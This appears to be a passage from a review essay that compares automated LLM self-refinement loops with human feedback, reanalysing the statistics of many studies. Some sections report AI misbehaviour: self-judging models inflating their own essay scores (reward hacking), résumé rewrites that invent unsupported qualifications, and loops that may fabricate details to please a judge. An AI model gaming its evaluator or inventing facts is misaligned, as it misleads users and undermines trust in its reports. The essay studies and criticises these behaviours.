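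The error messages helped most when they identified the fault. Across the configurations tested on HumanEval, the loop repaired 50–67% of the programs that failed because they used an undefined name. It repaired only 4–24% of those that failed an assertion, which usually means the program ran but gave the wrong result. An experienced programmer might explain such a logic error, but none took part in this experiment.

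The tests also kept the loop from breaking programs that already worked. In one run, when the loop left passing programs alone, the number of solved problems rose from 76 to 90 after the first round. When it revised every program, the first round broke seven more than it fixed. Without test results to determine when to stop, Llama broke 33 of the 76 programs that had been correct at the start.

The loop had an unusual advantage because it ran the same tests that determined the final score. Jie Huang and colleagues criticised a similar practice, in which a system uses the correct answer to decide when to stop. A programmer with only a few example tests should expect a smaller gain. The evaluation also didn't compare the loop with repeated sampling given the same amount of compute. Repeated sampling could have used the same tests to pick a passing program from several independent attempts,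 so we don't know how much of the gain required repair.

Using a better model helped more than adding the loop. Switching from Llama to Qwen2.5-Coder, a 3B model specialised for programming, raised the number of HumanEval problems solved by 57, while adding the loop to Llama raised it by 17. Qwen2.5-Coder solved an average of 133.6 problems in one attempt and 139.6 with the loop.

### When the judge's scores rise but the essays don't improve

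Essays can't be checked by running tests, so an automated loop usually relies on an LLM judge. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) studied loops in which the same model is both judge and author. They started with 23 college application essays written by people. In each of five rounds, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 scored the essay from 1 to 10 using a rubric and gave written feedback, and the same model then revised the essay. Human annotators with a background in the humanities scored the essays using the same rubric. Three of them rated each version, and none saw two versions from the same series.

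GPT-3.5 and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. Over the five rounds the model's scores rose well above the human ones, and in the last round the human scores fell. The two sets of scores clearly agreed only on grammar and punctuation, where both kept rising. On depth, detail and style, the human scores levelled off after one round or later declined. GPT-4 also gave inflated scores, but the gap was smaller and the human scores rose in the later rounds.

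The dialogue history seems to have mattered. When GPT-3.5 scored each essay without seeing any history, its ratings stayed close to the human ones. Pan and colleagues also let the author and the judge each see either one or three previous rounds. The gap appeared when both saw the same number of rounds and was larger with three than with one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was not statistically significant, though with 23 essays in each condition a moderate gap could have gone undetected.

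Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and the judge exploit the same misreadings of the rubric because they are the same model. This can't be the whole explanation, since the judge without history was also the same model and did not inflate its scores. The judge may instead have given drafts higher scores for following advice it could see in the dialogue. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, but it gives a second reason to get a separate final rating from a judge that has not seen the earlier rounds.

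There appears to be no replication with human raters and current models. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) studies a related problem, in which LLM judges that have no reference answer reward persuasive mistakes. The mistakes that fooled one judge also fooled judges from other model families, so switching to another company's model may not solve the problem. The paper proposes keeping the judge from anchoring on the answer it is scoring.

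### Fair baselines for human input

If a person helps with a mathematics problem, the automated baseline should include a majority vote that uses as much compute as the refinement loop. Voting needs answers that can match exactly, so it doesn't work for essays or interview answers. Mirzaei accepts that self-criticism may do better on such tasks, where voting, its strongest competitor, is unavailable. One alternative is to generate several independent drafts and have a judge pick the best. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) uses this design, comparing one draft and nine successive revisions with ten independent drafts. Both methods produce ten responses, but an exact comparison would also have to count the tokens used for critiques.

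If the task allows useful outside checks, the automated loop should have them. A programmer who tells a model that its code crashes on line 12 is only telling it what running the code would reveal. To find out what her expertise adds, we have to compare her feedback with a loop that can run the code and read the error messages.

The strongest model available to the user, used alone, is also a fair baseline. Qin and colleagues list a published score of 94.1% on GPQA-Diamond for Gemini 3.1 Pro with one answer per question. Their best system built around Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could also call on a weaker and a stronger Claude model, reached 88.4%. The scores come from different evaluations, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but changing the model may well have helped more than any refinement method. If ten minutes of a person's time only brings a weak model to the level a better one reaches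 alone, that time is worthwhile only if the better model is unavailable, too expensive or unsuitable for private data.

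## The interview-answer experiment

The interview study that Zhu and colleagues published in March 2026 comes closest to a direct test of automated refinement against human input. They took one answer to each of 50 questions about past behaviour and revised it with both versions of their system. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, ran the automated loop. A language model rated the answers before and after revision. In a second experiment, they measured how many rounds each method needed before the ratings stopped improving.

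| | Automated | Human-in-the-loop | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rise in rating, all 50 answers | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.705 |
| Weak answers that reached "Hire" | 21 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 0.0625 |
| Average number of rounds, first experiment | 5.0 | 1.0 | below 0.001 |
| Confidence, before and after | not measured | 3.16 and 4.16 | below 0.001 |
| Authenticity, before and after | not measured | 2.94 and 4.53 | below 0.001 |

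Zhu and colleagues conclude that the two methods raise ratings by comparable amounts, but that the human version trains the candidate better and takes fewer rounds. They also conclude that the automated loop lacks context rather than computation, which gives the paper its title.

### The average ratings

The human version's average gain was 0.06 points larger. If the p-value of 0.705 comes from a paired t-test, the 50 pairs give t = 0.38 and a standard error of 0.06/0.38, or about 0.16. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.06 ± 2.01 standard errors, or −0.26 to 0.38. If the automated gain is really 0.58, the human version's gain could be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.96.

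The experiment therefore shows neither that human input raised the ratings nor that the two methods are equally good. To call the gains comparable, Zhu and colleagues would have had to set in advance the largest difference they would consider unimportant, then rule out anything larger. The usual equivalence test does this with a 90% interval, which here runs from −0.20 to 0.32. That interval supports equivalence only if a difference of a third of a point is negligible, and the whole gain from revision is about 0.6 points.

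The experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The standard error implies that the paired differences had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. With 50 pairs, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.4 standard deviations, which is about 0.45 points here. The experiment could therefore reliably detect an added benefit from human input only if it was more than three-quarters as large as the automated gain. Detecting a difference of 0.2 points would take about 250 answers, and detecting one of 0.06 points would take about 2,700.

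Averaging over all 50 answers also makes a difference harder to see if it exists in only some of them. Answers that start with a high rating have little room to improve by either method, and Zhu and colleagues reported that only 36% to 38% of answers improved. If human input helps only the weaker half, the average effect over all 50 will be half the effect on those weaker answers.

### Five rounds against one

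The claim that human input takes "five times fewer" rounds comes from the stopping rule. The automated answers averaged 5.0 rounds, so nearly all of them reached the five-round limit, while the human version had a single round of questions. With a limit of ten, the same loop might have taken ten times as many rounds as the human version. The very small p-value confirms only that the two settings were different.

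The second experiment gives a better idea of how many rounds the methods needed. They averaged 0.54 and 0.70 rounds over 50 answers. These averages are below one because an answer that is good from the start needs no revision. If only the 25 weak answers needed revision, they took an average of 1.1 and 1.4 rounds. Most of the five rounds in the first experiment were probably unnecessary, and a loop that stopped when its ratings levelled off would have avoided them.

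A human round requires the applicant to read the questions, remember what happened and write a reply, which may take several minutes, while an automated round takes a few model calls. Even a true ratio of five to one would therefore not show that the human version is more efficient, because one human round may take far more time and effort than five automated ones.

### Confidence and authenticity

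The study's largest effects are the rises in confidence and authenticity, but Zhu and colleagues measured these only in the human version. They have no comparable figures for people who read an automated revision of their answer or practised alone for the same time. Working through an answer once may make anyone more confident the second time. Participants may also have guessed which result the researchers hoped for.

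The rise in authenticity is also hard to interpret because Zhu and colleagues do not make clear how the answers, which came from public sources, relate to their 50 participants. If the participants began with other people's answers, we would expect a low authenticity score at the start, and adding their own details would raise it almost by definition. If they began with their own answers, it is odd that they found them so inauthentic.

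When the applicant says that the quarrel was about payroll, she adds a missing fact to her own story. A participant who received a stranger's answer about a missed deadline could not know what happened to the stranger. He would have to guess or draw on his own experience, and the revised answer would then tell a different story from the original. Replacing a weak story with a better one may well raise the rating without supplying the missing fact.

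The published authenticity average of 4.53 is also impossible with 50 whole-number ratings, because their mean must be a multiple of 0.02. All four published averages would be possible with 49 participants, and half-point ratings would also explain the 4.53. Zhu and colleagues report an effect size of 3.21 for authenticity. If this is the average rise divided by the standard deviation of the rises, the standard deviation was only about 0.5. With a normal distribution, about 999 in 1,000 participants would then have given a higher score afterwards, which is unusually uniform for a personal rating.

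Zhu and colleagues also report that 100% of the answers in the human version included personal details. This confirms that the system used the replies it received, but it can't count as an advantage over the automated loop, which had no personal details to use.

They acknowledge that they did not test whether the gains last or whether candidates do better in real interviews. They also call for tests with other kinds of interviews, rating criteria and groups of participants. A real interview would be a much better test of the training benefit, since a candidate may feel more confident about an answer without delivering it any better.

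### A judge that cannot check the story

Because the rating model saw only the text of the answers, an automated loop could earn a higher rating by inventing useful details.

A study of résumés suggests that this does happen. In *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, Takano (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite ten fictional résumés for particular job descriptions. With an ordinary prompt, 58 of the 60 rewrites contained at least one claim the original did not support, and the average was 6.8 such claims. Most of the job descriptions included a requirement the original résumé explicitly did not meet. In a second set of runs with the same prompt, 47% of the rewrites implied that the candidate met it.

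Takano also tried a stricter prompt that told the model not to add unsupported facts, which cut the average number of unsupported claims from 6.8 to 0.9. However, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash rated the résumés with more unsupported claims as better matches for the job, at 4.88 versus 4.55 on a five-point scale. Takano attributes part of this gap to the invented qualifications, but the stricter prompt may also have made the model describe real experience more cautiously. Missing content probably doesn't explain the gap, because the stricter prompt preserved 99% of the original claims and the ordinary one 98%. Nobody compared these ratings with human ones.

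A newer model may not solve the problem. Sonnet 4.6 had sometimes invented names or contact details. Claude Fable 5 did not do this in a smaller test with the ordinary prompt, but 18 of its 20 résumés still contained unsupported claims.

GPT-4o-mini has other weaknesses as a judge. *MSQA* (2025), a test of graduate-level materials science, found that it often marked long answers as correct and accepted vague or irrelevant explanations. It also missed an error that the larger GPT-4o caught, where an answer described a solid electrolyte as an anode material. Such a judge might favour a loop that makes an answer longer in each of five rounds. These biases, like the inflated essay ratings that Pan and colleagues found, could hide a real advantage of the human version. But they could also favour the human version, because an applicant's replies make her answer longer and more specific.

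Model ratings may still be a fair measure of how well an answer reads. In *Towards Smarter Hiring* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored interview transcripts for qualities such as fluency, coherence and relevance, and their scores were close to those of human resources managers. But a manager who reads only the transcript can't check whether the story is true either, so replacing the model with a recruiter would only tell us more about how employers react to the answers.

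To find out, someone has to compare each detail with what the applicant remembers or with a record of the events. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) discusses the same difficulty for judges of research ideas, which may reward an idea for hiding the earlier work it resembles. Letting the judge search for sources did not remove the problem. The paper therefore proposes that judges record any claim they can't match to a source as unsupported, even if nothing contradicts it. Under this rule, the invented product launch would count against the answer because it isn't in the applicant's account.

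Zhu and colleagues propose a partial remedy, a simulated interviewer called the "bar raiser" that looks for weaknesses and challenges the candidate. Follow-up questions could expose an invented story, because the candidate would have to invent more details to answer them. Zhu and colleagues have not yet tested the idea quantitatively.

### Ratings without any revision

Zhu and colleagues did not have any unchanged answers rated a second time, so we don't know how much of the rise of 0.58 or 0.64 points would have appeared without revision.

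In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored the same answers 50 times. About 45% of the variation in their scores was noise, meaning differences between scores for the same answer. For GPT-4o-mini, about 58% of the variation reflected real differences between answers. If the interview ratings were equally noisy, an answer that first scored one point below average would score about 0.58 points below average when rated again, and would seem to have gained 0.42 points.

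This is a particular problem for the 25 weak answers if Zhu and colleagues identified them by their first rating. Some would probably have reached "Hire" if the same text had been rated again. Over all 50 answers, first ratings that were too high or too low should roughly cancel out, so the problem affects the average gain less.

The noise may have been much smaller. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined essay scoring and found that the cheaper models had a reliability between 0.90 and 1.00 after a single rating at temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's output. But each judge had its own consistent bias, which asking the same judge again did not correct. If the interview ratings used temperature 0, regression to the mean would explain little of the gain, but the concern about invented details would remain. Re-rating the original answers would have taken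 50 model calls and shown how large the noise was.

### Whether context made the difference

Zhu and colleagues base their claim about context partly on the second experiment. Rounds after the first added little, so they infer that the loop lacked facts rather than computation. But ratings would also level off if the answers already scored highly, or if the judge or the model's ability to revise were the limiting factor.

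The average ratings don't support the claim either. If a lack of facts had held the ratings down, supplying the facts should have raised them by clearly more than the automated loop did, but the difference was 0.06 points. The loop may plausibly have filled the gaps with invented details that the judge accepted. If so, the ratings can't show whether true facts matter.

A larger difference would still have been ambiguous, because Zhu and colleagues did not include an automated loop that received the person's replies as text. The human version had new facts, a person taking part and a set of probing questions to organise the revision, any of which could have helped. The questions might, for example, have led the model to structure the answer more clearly, whatever the replies contained.

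The experiment also tested only one use of added compute, having a small model rewrite its own answer. Even if five rounds of rewriting by GPT-4o-mini add little, other uses may add more. Repeated sampling did better than this kind of loop in Mirzaei's tests of small models on mathematics problems, and a stronger model might write a better answer in one attempt. No amount of compute could supply the applicant's missing facts, but a judge that can't recognise the right facts won't score an answer higher for including them.

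### The weak answers

The best evidence for Zhu and colleagues' explanation comes from the 25 initially weak answers. All 25 reached "Hire" with human input, and 21 did without it. The four answers whose outcomes differed all favored human input, which gives a p-value of 0.125 on the two-sided exact McNemar test. Zhu and colleagues report 0.0625 without saying whether it comes from a one-sided or a mid-p test.

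Other versions of the test give different answers. The asymptotic version, described by Fagerland and colleagues, divides the difference between the two kinds of discordant pair by the square root of their total number. Here that gives 4/√4 = 2, with a p-value of 0.046. A common correction subtracts one from the difference first, which gives 1.5 and a p-value of 0.13. They advise against the corrected version because it is too cautious, but accept the uncorrected one if the researcher can tolerate slightly too many false alarms. A defender of the study could therefore call the result significant.

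That conclusion would be very fragile. If one of the four automated failures had reached "Hire" on another run, the uncorrected test would give a p-value of 0.08. The effect size also depends heavily on single answers. Zhu and colleagues report a Cohen's h of 0.82, which is large by convention. Cohen's h compares two proportions on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. If one answer had failed in the human version, giving 24 successes out of 25, h would have been 0.42.

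The figures for weak answers are also hard to reconcile with the overall improvement rates. If 21 and 25 weak answers rose to "Hire", at least 42% and 50% of the 50 answers improved, but Zhu and colleagues report improvement rates of 36% to 38%. The figures may come from separate runs or reflect different definitions of improvement, so we can't tell how much the four discordant answers contributed to the overall difference in ratings.

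Still, if missing facts are the problem, we should expect human input to have an advantage on weak answers. The applicant can add the facts missing from her short answer about the deadline, while a strong answer has fewer gaps to fill. The result fits this explanation, but the four extra successes may equally have come from the probing questions, a lucky rating or a participant's better story.

Reading the four failed automated answers would help decide between these explanations. If they were vague because the model didn't invent details, a lack of facts is the likely cause. If they were detailed but badly organised, the facts may have mattered less than the questions.

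A repeat of the experiment would need more weak answers. Suppose the automated loop fails on 16% of them, as it did here, and the human version never fails. With 50 weak answers, there would be an 83% chance of at least six discordant pairs, enough for a two-sided exact p-value below 0.05. The researchers would also have to check the facts in the successful answers. A candidate has to defend the answer, so an automated answer that reached "Hire" with an invented story should not count as a success.

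## Experiments in which people correct drafts or actions

The applicant in the interview study knew things about her own life that the model could not know. People who review a business brief, a program or an agent's work often have no private facts to add, and help mainly by judging the work better than the model does. We can therefore learn more about human judgement from experiments on such tasks, if the automated version is a fair comparison.

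### Written criticism of business briefs

Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026), in *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, asked 411 finance and business professionals to review answers to 520 questions about listed companies, such as T-Mobile US's average profit margin over the past five years. Three chat models with web access wrote the answers. Participants saw the three answers to a question side by side, chose the best, and wrote what was good about it and what would improve it. Each review usually took two or three minutes, and the researchers collected 3,853 critiques. They call the method Subject Matter Expert Critique (SME-C).

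A model then revised the answers in two ways. For the critique-guided revision, it received a summary of the written comments and was told to apply the suggestions. For the vote-guided revision, it was told only which answer had won the vote and instructed to strengthen that answer with its own knowledge of finance and good practice. Another 100 professionals rated the winning answer and both revisions from 1 to 10, without knowing which was which. This test covered 50 questions on which the first reviewers had largely agreed about the best answer.

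| | Average rating | Questions on which it scored highest |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer, chosen by vote | 6.87 | 18 |
| Critique-guided revision | 7.33 | 22 |
| Vote-guided revision | 7.29 | 10 |

Both revisions scored significantly higher than the original but did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.70). That p-value implies a standard error of about 0.10 and a 95% interval of roughly −0.16 to 0.24 points for the benefit of written reasons over votes, so the average benefit was small at best. The 22 to 10 split in the last column is a little more favourable to the critiques, since a split at least that uneven would occur about 5% of the time if the two revisions were equally good. But the vote-guided revision did much better on some questions. In one case it cut a rambling answer from 1,643 words to 478, while the critique-guided revision kept much of the irrelevant material.

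The comments may have contained little that the model could not guess. The average suggestion was 12 words long, and nearly a third were blank or had five words or fewer. In the pilot survey, the most common requests were for clearer section headings, summaries or tables, and sources. Ling and colleagues had recruited people who regularly read or write business briefs, not specialists in each topic. A tax lawyer's objection to a paragraph on tax might have helped much more. The critiques also took a fair amount of professional time, about 20 minutes per question, because at least eight people reviewed each of the 50 questions.

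The experiment did not include a revision made without any human signal, but the vote-guided revision comes close. The professionals' vote selected the answer that the model revised, and the 0.42-point gain is measured against that same answer, so most of the gain must have come from the model's own revision. A fully automated version would also have to choose the starting answer. Human votes may have been valuable at that stage, but we don't know how often an LLM judge would have made the same choice as the professionals, or how much a worse choice would have lowered the final rating.

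The ratings also don't measure whether the revisions were accurate. Ling and colleagues warn that revision can introduce false claims, and recommend the method for judging how useful and well written a brief is, not for checking its figures. The risk is probably greater with the vote-guided prompt, which included an instruction to add outside knowledge.

### Why the weakest briefs gained most

The weakest original answers gained up to 4 points from revision, while those rated 9 or 10 lost an average of 2.2. Across the 50 questions, the correlation between the original answer's rating and the gain was −0.90. Ling and colleagues conclude that only answers below some level of quality should be revised, because revision can dilute the strengths of a good one.

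Part of this correlation comes from the arithmetic. The gain is the revised rating minus the original rating, so any luck that raises the original rating also lowers the gain, a form of regression to the mean. If the original and revised ratings were equally spread out but unrelated, the correlation would be −0.71. If they were unrelated and the revised ratings were half as spread out as the original ones, it would be −0.89. The observed figure is therefore about what we would expect if a good original were no more likely than a bad one to produce a good revision.

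This could happen because revision brings every brief to a similar standard, or because the ratings are noisy. With about ten ratings per question and a standard deviation of about 2, a question's average could easily be off by 0.6 points. That is probably too little to explain the whole 2.2-point drop, so some strong answers probably did get worse. To measure how much worse, one group of raters could identify the strong originals, and a second group could rate them again alongside their revisions.

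The significance tests also treated the 500 ratings as independent, although they came from only 100 people and 50 questions. The reported p-values, all at or below 0.0012, therefore overstate the evidence for an average gain.

### Explaining why a program fails

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) tested human judgement more cleanly in an older study of programming, *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, by varying only whether a person or GPT-4 explained what was wrong with a program. They took 40 programs by GPT-4 that had failed their tests. For each program, two of the 16 participants each wrote an explanation, and GPT-4 wrote two of its own. GPT-4 then made 25 attempts at a repair from each explanation, and the tests determined which repairs worked.

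| Share of repairs that passed | GPT-4's explanation | Human explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory problems | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview problems | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition problems | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All problems | 33.3% | 52.6% |

The problem statement and the tests contained everything needed for a correct program, so the participants' advantage came from better diagnosis. Olausson and colleagues found obvious mistakes in 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations and in 7 of the 80 human ones. Only two human explanations included blocks of code or pseudocode, so GPT-4 was not simply copying a solution from them. People were somewhat more likely to propose a different overall approach, while GPT-4 more often proposed a small change to a line.

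The experiment doesn't show that a person's time helped more than additional model calls would have. Olausson and colleagues did not record how long each explanation took, but participants wrote five each in sessions of about an hour, an average of up to about 12 minutes per explanation. In that time, GPT-4 could have written many new programs to check against the tests. The researchers say they were studying the quality of feedback, not comparing the two approaches with equal resources.

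They did compare GPT-4's own repairs with repeated sampling for the same number of generated programs. Writing ten programs and repairing each one once solved 5% more problems than writing 20 new programs. Writing two programs and repairing each one ten times solved 3% fewer than writing 22 new ones. So when tests were available to select a program, repair was only slightly better than repeated sampling, and sometimes worse.

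A stronger model can also supply better explanations. GPT-3.5 solved more problems when GPT-4 explained the faults in its programs than it did with its own explanations or with repeated sampling. Any critic stronger than GPT-4 might therefore have helped it as much as people did. Models have become far better at programming since 2023, and people may no longer have an advantage on puzzles like these. Repeating the experiment today would require programs that a current model fails to repair, and explanations from both people and the strongest available model.

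### Taking over from an agent

A person can also correct a mistake directly, without explaining it. *ProSoftArena* (2026) tests AI agents that operate professional software, such as design and statistics programs, with a mouse and keyboard. In one experiment, GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-VL, a weaker open model, worked in the code editor VSCode under three conditions: alone, with an expert who watched and could take control at any time, and with the option of asking an expert to carry out a step.

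| | Alone | Agent can ask | Expert can take over | Expert's operating time per task with takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, basic operations | 55.6% | 55.6% | 100% | 16.0 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL, basic operations | 38.9% | 38.9% | 100% | 20.8 s |
| GPT-5, longer tasks | 26.7% | 33.3% | 73.3% | 47.5 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL, longer tasks | 6.7% | 13.3% | 66.7% | 62.4 s |

These percentages are consistent with a set of 18 basic operations and 15 longer tasks. If those were the counts, Qwen2.5-VL completed one of the 15 longer tasks alone and ten when an expert could take over. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

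But the experts may have done much of the work. Across all the software in the benchmark, a person working alone takes an average of 14.8 seconds to complete a basic operation and 83.1 seconds to complete a longer task. With takeover, the experts spent more than 14.8 seconds operating the software on each basic operation, and 57% to 75% of the 83.1-second average on the longer tasks. These comparisons are rough because the VSCode tasks may be slower than average, but they also leave out the time the experts spent watching. To show that takeover saves labour, the researchers would have to time the same experts doing the same VSCode tasks alone. They also don't report how many experts took part or whether the experts knew how the tasks would be scored.

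The option to request help made little difference because the agents hardly used it. Neither model used it on any basic operation, though they failed about half of these operations. On the longer tasks, GPT-5 used it an average of 0.3 times per task and Qwen2.5-VL 0.2 times, and each completed one more task than it had without it.

When the agent could ask for help, the 15 longer tasks took about 40 seconds of expert operating time in total and produced one extra success. With takeover, each extra success took about 100 seconds. A single extra success may well be luck, but these figures give no reason to think that help on request is less useful than takeover, or that the help itself was poor. The larger problem was that the agents failed to recognise when they needed help.

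### Deciding when to ask

*Requesting Expert Reasoning* (Wang, He and Lu, 2026) tests an agent that plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools. A fixed rule, rather than the model's own judgment, determines when the system contacts a person. The system counts a failure when the agent takes too many steps on part of a task, and it contacts a person once consecutive failures exceed a set limit, which was three in the main experiment. Ten people with experience of the game served as experts, and each took part in one trial of all 15 tasks.

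The experiment compared several versions of the system. In the simplest version with human input, the expert read a log of the agent's actions and wrote advice. In the full version, a second language model asked the expert questions and turned the replies into a plan. The table shows results for the larger of the two models tested in this role.

| | Medium tasks completed | Hard tasks completed | Expert's time on hard tasks |
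|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 64% | 10% | none |
| Expert reads the log and advises | 86% | 68% | 310 s |
| Language model questions the expert | 96% | 82% | 79 s |

Every version completed all the easy tasks. On the hard tasks, the simple version produced most of the improvement. The questioning mainly helped by cutting the expert's time by three-quarters. It may also have raised the success rate, from 68% to 82%. If there were five hard tasks, and so 50 trials of each version, those rates are 34 and 41 successes, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

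The experts knew how the game works, for example that stone can be mined only with a pickaxe, and that an agent wandering on the surface should dig down to find it. The first is in any guide to the game, while the second also requires seeing what the agent is doing wrong. Wang and colleagues argue that a game wiki could not give advice suited to the agent's situation, but they did not test this. The test would have been easy because the questioning model had learned to send queries and read the results, with the expert's replies in place of search results, so it could have searched a wiki instead.

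The agent that worked alone had other disadvantages. The researchers had removed a memory of solutions from earlier runs so that the agent would have to plan each task from scratch, but this memory might have supplied some of the same knowledge without a person. The versions with human input could also respond to advice such as "get out of the desert" with a ready-made manoeuvre that moved the agent forward for ten seconds. Some of the gain may have come from this manoeuvre, which a program could have triggered after repeated failures. We therefore can't attribute the rise from 10% to 82% to the experts' knowledge alone.

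Wang and colleagues then varied the number of failures allowed before the system asked for help. For a wooden sword, a medium task, the agent succeeded every time with limits of up to five. For a stone pickaxe, a hard task, raising the limit from one to three cut the expert's share of the total time from nearly 30% to 10%, but success fell sharply at higher limits. Further attempts used more computation and sometimes left the agent unable to recover. Allowing more failures can therefore save the expert's time on easy tasks, but it can make the agent fail at hard ones.

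They also found that the expert never spent less than about 50 to 60 seconds on the stone pickaxe, and inferred that some human involvement is essential. But reading a request and writing a reply take time even if a guide contains the answer.

### Training a model on people's votes

People can also influence a model's later answers without correcting any particular one. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied ten AI agents that trained chat assistants. All ten started from the same NVIDIA model, which could continue text but had not been trained as an assistant. Each agent had six days and up to 1,000 GPU-hours (hours of use of one graphics processor). Visitors to a conference on language models and people online then asked their own questions, saw answers from two unnamed assistants and voted for the better one.

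In the second stage, each agent received between 213 and 276 of these comparisons involving its own assistant. Each comparison included the question, both answers and the vote, but no corrections from the voters. The agent then had three more days and 500 GPU-hours to improve the assistant before people compared the assistants again.

Yue Huang and colleagues compared the agents' ratings in each round with those of NVIDIA's own assistant, which did not change. They adjusted the ratings for length and formatting because voters tended to prefer longer, more heavily formatted answers. Eight of the ten agents improved relative to NVIDIA's assistant, and the median gain across all ten was 28 points. A gain of that size would raise an agent's share of the votes against a previously equal opponent from 50% to about 54%.

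We can't tell how much of this gain came from the votes, because no agent had the extra three days without them. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain, since a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur 11% of the time if each agent were equally likely to gain or lose ground. The agents based on Step 5 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash had two of the larger gains, of 98 and 68 points, but they had joined the first stage about two days late and may have benefited more than the others from the extra time.

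The largest gain suggests that the votes were useful. The assistant trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had been last in the first round, with a median answer of 61 tokens. After its agent received the votes, the median rose to 508 tokens and the assistant's gap to NVIDIA's shrank from 207 points to 35. The longer answer had won 72% of the decisive votes in the first round, and the agent could have found this pattern in its own comparisons. But it might have learned the same thing from an LLM judge. WildBench, a benchmark that uses such a judge, had ranked the first-round assistants almost as people did, with a correlation of 0.95 before the adjustment for style.

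Better ratings also did not mean better performance in general. The median benchmark result barely changed, and changes in benchmark results had no clear relation to changes in human ratings. Voters' ratings rose for the assistant trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash, but so did its score on a test of compliance with harmful requests, from 2.6 to 24.5 (lower is safer). The voters had not been asked to judge safety, so their preferences were an incomplete guide to what the agents should improve.

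The first stage of the study had too few agents to show whether using more computation is associated with better ratings. The correlation between the GPU-hours an agent used and its assistant's human rating was −0.21, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.75 to 0.5. With ten agents, a correlation has to be beyond about 0.65 in either direction to be distinguishable from chance. The result also depends heavily on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which used 999 GPU-hours to train the assistant with the very short answers. Without that agent, the correlation is 0.05.

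The main problem, which a larger sample would not solve, is that the agents chose how much computation to use. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 19 GPU-hours because its assistant had done well on its own test, while other agents spent many hours on failed or unhelpful training runs. An agent that trains models badly may use more computation because it is struggling. To measure the effect of computation, the researchers would have to randomly assign different budgets to the same agent. Even then, they would be measuring the effect of computation used in training, which may be very different from the effect of extra computation used to revise one answer.

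### When human writing makes a story worse

Adding human text can also lower the quality of the result. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2023), in *More human than human*, compared stories written entirely by a language model with stories that alternated between human and model text. In two tests with roughly 500 participants each, readers preferred the stories written entirely by the model, contrary to the researchers' expectation. They also rated the stories for logic, plausibility, clarity and novelty.

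The people in this experiment wrote passages of the story themselves, whereas the finance professionals and the programmers assessed a draft and left the rewriting to the model. Because the story was invented, they also had no facts to supply that the model lacked. Alternating between human and model may have made the story worse, because each had to continue a plot and style that the other had begun. Or the human passages may have been less enjoyable to read.

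Stories that alternated between two people, or between two separate runs of the model, would help separate these explanations. The models of 2023 were also weaker writers than current ones, so a person adding passages today would have to meet a higher standard. But the result in *More human than human* doesn't rule out a benefit from human judgement. A person who chose between two endings, or pointed out a hole in the plot, could improve the story without writing any of it.

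## Experiments with planted errors, checklists and simulated users

Researchers can more easily separate the facts a person supplies from her judgement if they simulate the person. They plant an error in a good answer, or hide a fact from the model, and have a second model play a user who points out the error or knows the fact. They then know what the help contains and can vary it. For example, a simulated job applicant could reveal in one run that the quarrel in her story was about payroll. In another run she could say only that the story is wrong, and in a third she could say nothing.

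Simulation also makes it practical to run thousands of trials. But simulated users, unlike real ones, can always point out the planted error and will do so any number of times. Researchers also partly determine how much the user can add when they choose what the model lacks.

### Repairing planted errors

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, started with 500 difficult questions, including programming tasks, mathematics problems and logic puzzles, and answers from OpenAI's o3 model. Gemini 3 Flash then made four faulty versions of each answer, with one planted error in each:

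- a reversal of cause and effect, such as a claim that higher interest rates forced inflation up, when inflation had forced the central bank to raise rates
- the omission of a crucial detail, such as the condition that limits a database command to inactive users, without which the command deletes every user
- a swap of one name, number or software library for a plausible wrong one
- a reversal of logic, such as an instruction to install a program only if the user is not an administrator

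Gemini 3 Flash also wrote three short replies to each faulty answer in the style of a hurried user. One reply gave the correction, one named the problem without solving it, and one said only that the answer was wrong. Human annotators checked 64 of the faulty answers and confirmed that 92% were wrong.

Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, then revised the answers with and without these replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which saw the correction, decided whether each revision had fixed the error.

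| Errors fixed | No feedback | "Something is wrong" | What the problem is | How to fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 89.7% | 92.8% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 59.5% | 65.9% | 80.8% |

The order of the columns is more reliable than the exact figures. The two middle columns come from 400 answers, while the others come from 2,000. An appendix gives lower rates for Gemini 3 Flash: 81.7% without feedback, 84.9% with the bare complaint and 90.9% when the reply named the problem. On those figures, naming the problem raised the rate by 9 points, about as much as the full correction does in the table. The paper also gives different rates for Qwen3-8B elsewhere, reporting a rise from 42.7% to 77.9%.

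Most of these questions contained everything needed to answer them correctly, so the two weaker kinds of feedback added judgement but no new facts. In the table, they account for up to 6.5 points of Gemini 3 Flash's 9.3-point gain, but only about half of Qwen3-8B's 31.6-point gain. The smaller model apparently needed to be given the correction more often because it could not fix the error even when the error's location was identified.

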